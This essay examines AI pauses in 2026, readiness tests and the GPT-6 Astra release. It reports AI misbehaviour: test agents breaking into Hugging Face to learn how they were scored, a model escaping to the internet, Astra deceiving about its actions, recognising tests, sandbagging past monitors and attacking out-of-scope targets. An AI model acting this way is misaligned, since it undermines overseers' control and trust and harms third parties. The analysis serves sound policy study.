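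Buterin objects that this is equivalent to the nationalist version, in which America races because Americans are the good guys. He applies an old test, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every developer who believes in its own good intentions speeds up, all of them will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also says the two sides are closer in practice than they look, because Alexander supports a global pause. Alexander confirms this in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

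Buterin's test counts against racing, but a rule of "I'll stop if you stop" passes it easily. Yet if everyone follows that rule, they may never stop, because each is waiting for someone else to go first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a sensible solution. One company stops its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and says publicly that it will resume if nobody follows. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with five rivals. Irving admits that this conditional promise is harder to keep than it sounds, because the company has to judge whether the others have really followed, and companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence. Even so, a failed attempt would set the company back only a few months.

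### How a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a long list of ways a pause could do harm even if somebody managed to impose one. He does not group them, but many work in similar ways.

A pause can move dangerous work instead of ending it. Researchers may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or continue in secret. If the rules exempt national security, the work may shift from civilian laboratories to military ones, which are less open and more focused on weapons. An international agreement gives each party a reason to cheat and to accuse the others of cheating, and an accusation could start a conflict. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that cheating can go on for many years.

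Progress can also accumulate during a pause. If companies stop training models but engineers keep improving chips and methods, the first model after the pause may be far more capable than the last one before it, and nobody will have had time to adjust to anything in between. For example, if the computing power that a company can afford doubles every year, it grows eightfold during a three-year pause. In the worst case, the pause lasts until a dangerous system can run on an ordinary home computer, and then no government can control it. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* makes the milder prediction that progress would partly catch up afterwards, so powerful AI would arrive later but the final, critical stage would be shorter.

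Several of the dangers Bostrom describes concern trust. A pause that comes too early achieves nothing and makes people less willing to accept one when it would help. The public may also stop listening to campaigners if they demand a pause, nobody pauses, and nothing terrible happens. Something like this may have happened after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause that no major developer observed.

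Calling for a pause can also do political harm. It can convince governments that AI is worth racing for, turn AI into a partisan issue, and drive a few people to violence. It can make companies defensive and lead them to ignore their own safety staff. Legislators may also respond with rules that add a lot of paperwork but do little to improve safety.

Finally, even a successful pause has drawbacks. A government that builds the controls needed to enforce a long pause may keep them afterward. People also remain exposed to existing dangers that better AI might have reduced. Bostrom fears, too, that a stagnant economy would make people see life as a fight over fixed resources. If Buchanan and Powell are also right that insecurity makes people turn against outsiders, the pause would make humanity less mature.

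The list of harms from a pause contains no probabilities, and a race can cause many of the same harms. For example, governments can move AI into military laboratories without a pause. But the harms on the list are hard to prevent together. To stop work moving abroad or underground, governments need stronger enforcement, which makes the system of control more dangerous. To prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, they must restrict chips and research as well as training, which makes the pause more burdensome and gives more people a reason to cheat.

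### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, no leading AI company had stopped a major part of its training because it was frightened by what its systems had done. Between 11 and 13 July that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to find out how the test scored them.

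Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI then paused part of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. This pause lasted two weeks. By 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later that month another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

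Amodei's reaction was more surprising, because in January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the industry had to adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

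Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

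Pressure was also coming from employees. Amodei's essay links its slogan to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees in the industry, and several researchers had resigned with public warnings. Employees have more influence here than in most industries, because few people can do the work and rival firms compete to hire them. In 1974, too, the people who asked for the halt were the ones doing the experiments.

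President Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and not legally binding.

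Diplomacy also moved a little. After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). Neither government promised to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds the hotline and wants more cooperation, but also wants to keep denying China advanced chips. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan partly because it would have preserved an American lead while the controls took shape, and Chinese officials could make the same complaint.

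Binding laws on AI have advanced mostly outside Washington, and none of those described here requires a company to wait before it builds a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of the most capable general models since August 2025. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The law that made this change also banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children, or intimate images of people who have not consented, from 2 December 2026. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. People in Washington are still arguing over whether a federal law should override such state laws,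 as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic slowed down further in the autumn. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). UA.News reports that more than a hundred employees were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved, and that staff had dealt with over 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems.

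These pauses are evidence against the claim that no AI company will ever hold back. Two of the leading developers did so within five months, at some disadvantage to themselves, after incidents that hurt nobody, including a break-in at a software company. This is better than Haldane expected, since he thought people would need another world war or two to learn their lesson.

But the companies chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The delay is probably genuine, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI's claims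 about its repairs also rest partly on its word. METR and another group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Meanwhile, the reason for slowing down grew stronger. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A six-week delay is small compared with that speedup.

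### Fourteen days, ninety days or many years

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would include what he calls a speed limit. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he had compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. Under the speed limit, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

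The rule slows the cycle in which each new AI model helps researchers build a better one. If a cycle takes four months, adding 14 days slows it by about 10 per cent. If AI shortens the cycle to two weeks, adding 14 days halves its speed. A 60-day wait allows at most six cycles a year, however capable the models become. The limit therefore has little effect now but would have much more if progress sped up dramatically, which is when people would need it. Its weak point is the exemption for safety research, because the company itself decides which research qualifies.

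*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout, would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of training, which made the headlines, appears to matter least. It would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

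Lifland welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so such a long slowdown would need an international agreement. He proposes a national version of Irving's conditional pause, in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

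Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the danger, American companies could gain much of that time by slowing down together and using up their lead over China. If alignment takes ten years, the lead will be too short and a slowdown will require a deal with China. Nobody knows how long it will take, but a government that prepares for only two years may have no agreement in place when the lead runs out. If it prepares for ten, it can end the slowdown early if the work is finished sooner.

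Häggström, who had earlier criticised Bostrom's case for haste, wants Anthropic to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, so the company would be offering humanity less than three extra months of life. He compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He believes anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

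That principle is hard to dispute, but it supports stopping only if stopping causes a delay. If a rival takes Anthropic's place within three months, the delay will be about as short as the waits Häggström finds so inadequate, unless Anthropic's example persuades others to stop too. He would probably reply that a company refusing to take part in something monstrous doesn't need to prove that its refusal will succeed.

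Amodei argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he is so confident, or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody. Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on who else pauses, so if Amodei would still refuse, rivalry with China isn't his main reason for continuing.

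A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They want the companies to agree on the limits, whereas Amodei wants them in law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI rightly argues that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same, which is also a reason to have inspectors.

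Other people reject any slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, Freedom Bunker reports. He objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also suspects that big companies with many lawyers want to write rules that keep newcomers out. Buterin, who shares little of Le Pogam's enthusiasm for speed, explains that this suspicion comes naturally to people who expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution and no more. They mainly fear that a few companies in one country will decide who benefits.

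The complaint about officials is partly unfair, because Amodei asks that decisions to block a model follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland). But a formal process may not restrain a president who wants to punish a company. The complaint about newcomers is weaker for the speed limit than for most regulation, because the limit applies only to firms that train frontier models, so it wouldn't affect a video start-up. But the limit would protect today's leaders from a rival that hoped to overtake them by letting its AI improve itself as fast as possible.

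## Proposed tests of collective readiness

Every slowdown needs a rule for ending it, whether it lasts fourteen days or many years. A readiness criterion is a stated condition that people must meet before they build or deploy a capability. The driving test is one example. The examiner can see whether a learner stops at a red light, and doesn't work for the learner's family. Many learners fail, and passing is related to driving safely.

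A test of whether societies are ready for advanced AI should do as well on the same four questions. Can people observe whether a society has met the condition? Can a society fail? Who judges? Does meeting the condition track the abilities people care about, which are foreseeing dangers, agreeing on a response, showing restraint and correcting mistakes? A test can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, a written exam on road signs could have an independent examiner and fail half the candidates, yet still pass some who cannot steer.

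### Consensus and consent

The best-known test comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" for building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

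The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, and a count might not be enough anyway. Suppose nine researchers in ten put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 50 per cent. Nearly everyone thinks the risk is small, but the average estimate is almost 6 per cent. Researchers don't currently have even that level of agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly. Many of the people who know most about these systems also work for the companies that build them.

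A precise test could work as follows. The American and Chinese academies of science would each appoint a panel, and the ban would end only if at least nine tenths of each panel put the risk below 1 per cent. Those numbers would be arbitrary, but useful rules such as speed limits also rely on somewhat arbitrary numbers.

Public support is easier to measure. In a poll that the institute released with its statement, about 64 per cent of American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. About 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. A year later, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government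 to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. Campaigners like to quote such figures, and wording can move a poll by many points, but a different wording is very unlikely to turn 2 per cent into a majority.

These answers are not a refusal of any particular system. A woman may think AI is moving too fast and still want the next model's help with her daughter's illness. Millions of people who worry about AI also pay for it, but paying to use a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to a risk of extinction, even if a company could call it a kind of consent. People who have never used a chatbot bear the same risk.

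A bare majority seems too little for a step nobody could undo. Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, even though a later amendment can repeal an earlier one. If superintelligence needed the support of two thirds of Americans, the share who don't think AI is moving too fast would have to double, and all of them would have to be in favour. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people who would bear the risk.

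American law currently puts the burden on people who want to stop AI development. A company doesn't need permission to train a more capable model, but its opponents may need a supermajority in Congress to override a presidential veto. Wiblin explains that after the November 2026 elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 and 67. The election result is weak evidence about public consent, since Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voters' backlash.

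Consent also means more if people understand what they are agreeing to. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) cites a national survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. A team of scientists and philosophers who had examined earlier systems in detail found no strong candidate for consciousness. The public may turn out to be right, but a referendum held now would partly measure impressions voters had picked up from films. A panel of ordinary citizens with a few months to question experts, like the one in Cambridge in 1976, would give a better-informed answer, though from far fewer people.

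### When a halt would end

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any AI training run of more than 10^24 calculations and monitors runs above 10^22. The treaty would have no end date, but they suggest conditions for lifting the ban: researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and the world has a single, jointly monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might also want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

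This proposal is closer to a test of society than most, because it covers institutions as well as machines. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would judge the results. Both countries would have to agree to any change, and they would hold a conference every three years to review how the treaty was working.

Requiring two governments to agree makes a premature launch less likely. If superintelligence is still dangerous and each government independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, both make this mistake only 4 per cent of the time. But the requirement also makes waiting too long more likely. If superintelligence is safe and each government, again independently, has a 20 per cent chance of failing to see it, the ban wrongly continues 36 per cent of the time. This trade-off is sensible when the harm from launching too early is permanent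 and the harm from waiting isn't. However, the governments' judgments might not be independent, since both could rely on the same scientists or face a recession that only AI seemed likely to end.

Other countries could recommend changes, which the council would be free to ignore. The Marshall Islanders had a similar right when they petitioned the United Nations about nuclear tests.

A deeper problem with the alignment condition is that researchers would build their record on the systems the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in advanced systems, at a stage when people could not recover from failure. The field could therefore have a decade of excellent results on permitted systems and still be unready for advanced ones.

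The test also cannot take forever. The draft uses an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If the treaty failed to slow this progress, a system that takes 10^26 calculations today would take fewer than 2 × 10^21 in ten years, below even the monitoring threshold. The draft therefore restricts research too, a step it treats as undesirable but unavoidable.

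A pause of fixed length would be a simpler test. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, whose writer thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale. The plan doesn't rely on the passage of time alone, since its central element is a joint system of regulation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Time alone would be a poor test because the years would pass whether or not anyone had become readier to govern AI. Lifland, who belongs to the same group, wants to prevent dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". That is a better goal, but somebody would have to decide who counts as "we".

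### Companies that mark their own work

AI developers have written the most detailed tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels for several dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cyber security if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

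Testers can observe whether a model does these things. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards, both during development and before release, and decide whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Reaching Critical does not itself count as failing, and "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. The company's leaders make the decision with advice from an internal group.

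In late September 2026, OpenAI also set out how a developer might make a safety case before training a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it puts the burden of proof on the builder rather than the inspector. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's approach would be far better than present practice if the company fully carried it out, though perhaps still not enough.

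A safety case can still go badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Engineers had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft, but it missed the danger. A public review in 2009 found that they had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe.

For now, Lifland opposes relying on safety cases to set the pace of AI development. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak for people to avoid contested judgement calls. His group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check a cap much more easily than a safety case, but a company could stay under the cap and still build something dangerous.

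Even honest people find it hard to judge themselves. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the release would do more harm than good on average unless other people gain at least $10 billion from it. But if the company would pay for only a twentieth of any damage, its expected cost is $1 billion, far less than the $10 billion it would earn. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI with the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations. American regulators had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people.

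Competition has affected the tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once promised a pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that version 3.0, in force since that month, dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the danger, but a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own system any safer.

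Companies sometimes hold back models that do badly on their own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. This is evidence that the tests can affect release decisions. But Altman also said that the model wouldn't have been good for users, so OpenAI had a business reason to drop it as well as a safety one. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

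The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the companies judge the risks. In his second essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and requiring government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it. Lifland supports this, and thinks the government should be able to block a model despite "many huge problems" with that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body for early 2027. However, a court might treat an agreement among rivals on when to slow down as an illegal restriction of competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing American exemptions give only partial protection.

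### Scores for countries

Several organisations assess whole countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies, and the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, covers 188. Both mostly measure how well a country could use AI. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire that helps governments find gaps in their laws and institutions, and it doesn't rank countries. The Sentience Readiness Index, by Rost, who runs the non-profit Harder Problem Project, assesses whether 31 jurisdictions are prepared for the possibility that AI systems have feelings.

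| Index | What it covers | Highest score | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF (2023) | Digital networks, skills, innovation, regulation | Singapore, 0.80 out of 1 | 0.77 |
| Oxford Insights (2024) | Government, technology firms, data and networks | United States, 87 out of 100 | 87 |
| UNESCO | Law, society, economy, education, technology | No overall score | No overall score |
| Sentience Readiness Index (2026) | Law, institutions, research, professions, public debate, adaptability | United Kingdom, 49 out of 100 | 45 |

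A high score for adopting AI is some evidence that a country could also refuse it. A government that can install AI in its tax offices can probably run an inspectorate, and the IMF gives higher scores to countries whose laws adapt to new kinds of business. But a country whose firms, schools and hospitals depend on AI would lose more by refusing it. The United States came first in the Oxford index for 2024, and in January 2025 its new president rescinded the order on dual-use models. Italy ranks 24th out of 31 in Rost's index, with 24 points, but in the spring of 2023 its data protection authority got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks over privacy. One privacy dispute doesn't make Italy mature, but Italy did tell a popular AI company to stop, and none of these indexes measures that.

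In Rost's results, the average score is 33, and no jurisdiction rises above "partially prepared", the band from 40 to 59. The average is 50 for research but only about 17 for the readiness of professions such as medicine, law and journalism. A country may therefore have a good institute for the study of consciousness but no advice for doctors whose patients are grieving for a chatbot.

The scores are rough, though. Rost had AI language models produce them and people review them. When he repeated the scoring, the Netherlands ranged from 30 to 50, and he advises readers not to make much of small differences in rank. The index also gives credit for committees that could one day consider whether AI can suffer, even if they have shown no particular interest in the subject. China gets 35 points for institutional engagement for its AI ethics committees, which work on security and social stability.

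Averages also hide weaknesses. If Rost had scored each jurisdiction by its weakest category, the United States and France would share first place with 25 points and the United Kingdom would drop to 20. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) uses this stricter approach for military AI. A system has to reach a minimum in each of five areas, including its alignment, the quality of its data and the training of its users, so excellent data can't make up for poorly trained users. An index of countries could also set a minimum for each category.

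Adding up national readiness scores wouldn't measure the readiness of the world. If thirty countries are ready to hold back and one other isn't, that one may decide what happens. Scores for single countries also can't show whether governments trust one another enough to stop together, because that depends on relations between countries.

### "Not ready"

Some people give their opinion on readiness without proposing a test. In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, where he had been senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. People who quote him often leave out his distinction between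 being ready now and being on course to be ready in time.

A judgement like Brundage's can account for things that no checklist covers, such as whether companies listen to worried staff. Brundage also had inside knowledge of a leading company and was saying something unwelcome about his own field. But his criteria exist only in his head, so nobody else can use them to determine who passes. Experts looking at the same companies may also disagree. Amodei thinks that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, but also that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the second claim without arguing for it, and considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate.

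Such opinions would be more useful if the people who gave them said what would change their minds. If Brundage had named five things the world lacked in 2024, anyone could now check how many exist.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case for comparing the tests because the company itself said the model was dangerous. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities and would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate it before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training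 data, so it built a new version of the test from twenty recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another exercise, it took over a computer through a well-protected web browser.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest cyber abilities.

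OpenAI had reasons for confidence in Astra. In its tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI also placed decoy targets near some very hard tasks to see whether a model would break into them instead of doing the work. The previous model tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also argued that models like this should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and withholding Astra would have delayed that help.

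There were also reasons for doubt. Someone who tried ten different tricks, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of working, would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time, although OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone and uses other software to monitor for abuse. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could do badly on purpose, when researchers told it to, without the monitors detecting it. According to Rodriguez, testers found that Astra recognised tests about half the time, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The UK's AI Security Institute didn't publish its tests until three weeks after the release. In those tests, an early version of Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's decoy result,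 because the set-ups differed, but the public had only OpenAI's figure on release day.

| Test | Was the world ready for Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | No, if the test applies | Outside testers were unsure, and nobody asked the public |
| Draft treaty | No | Its training almost certainly exceeded the limit |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes | OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient |
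| National indexes | No answer | They score countries, whatever the model |
| Brundage's judgement | No, unless much had changed since 2024 | OpenAI itself spoke of an "AGI era" |

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't strictly apply to Astra, which isn't a superintelligence. The draft treaty clearly would apply, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, had already used about four times the permitted computing, and Astra is far more capable. Under the treaty, OpenAI could not have trained Astra, whatever safeguards it adopted, and nobody would have discovered how good the model was at hacking. OpenAI's own framework let the company build the model, measure it and then decide what to do. That produces much better evidence, but only after the dangerous model exists.

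The tests also differ in who has to prove what. Under the statement and the treaty, development stops until somebody shows that it is safe. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues instead want the government to specify thresholds at which AI that does AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and to push companies away from the riskiest work only once they cross a threshold. Even then, they aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides. So when testers can't tell whether a model is safe, development stops under the statement and the treaty but continues under the recommendations.

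OpenAI's limits on access to Astra were a reasonable compromise because they treated the ability to write cyber attacks differently from the ability to draft letters. The weak point was that OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests, judged the results and earned the money. A government agency with the same evidence might well have allowed the same release. But if the testers' doubts were as Rodriguez describes, the agency should have asked for a few more weeks, and OpenAI would have lost little by waiting.

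### A test that nobody can pass

Critics of strict criteria say that a test hard enough to matter would never end. Statistics partly supports this. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, testers need to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, because a system that failed exactly that often would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a run. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they need about three million. This calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can often tell when it is being tested.

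Testing airliners presents the same difficulty. Regulators want a catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems to be rarer than once in a billion flying hours, which is about 114,000 years and too long to test. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from what they know about each part and how the parts fit together. AI developers can't do this yet, because they don't understand their systems well enough to know what the parts are. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible even for the narrower systems that armies use. They would accept extensive testing that finds no violation of certain rules.

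The critics are right that some conditions can never be met, like Bess's demand for complete certainty. People who propose such conditions should call them bans. But a strict test isn't faulty just because everyone is failing it. If no one can show that a new kind of reactor won't melt down, the sensible response is to look for another design rather than build it. A test should be stricter when the system's failure would do more harm. A few thousand trials are enough to pass an AI system that may leak customers' addresses, because its maker can apologise, pay compensation and repair it. For one that might end civilisation, a few thousand trials are very little evidence of safety, and in Bostrom's model of testing even a very dangerous system usually passes.

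A fixed date for review would answer part of the complaint. The draft treaty's conference every three years at least makes governments reconsider whether the conditions still make sense. But the conference can end without a decision, in which case the ban continues.

### A test that everybody can cheat

Once people know how a test works, they can prepare for the test instead of for the thing it measures. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Some governments likewise tried to raise their position in the World Bank's ranking of how easy it was to do business in each country. The bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after investigators found that its own staff had altered figures for China, Saudi Arabia and other countries.

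AI adds a new kind of cheating, because the system being tested may game the test itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how a test scored them. Astra's ability to recognise tests is a milder form of the same problem. A developer could also train a model until it passes every published alignment test, but the model may have learned mainly what those tests look like.

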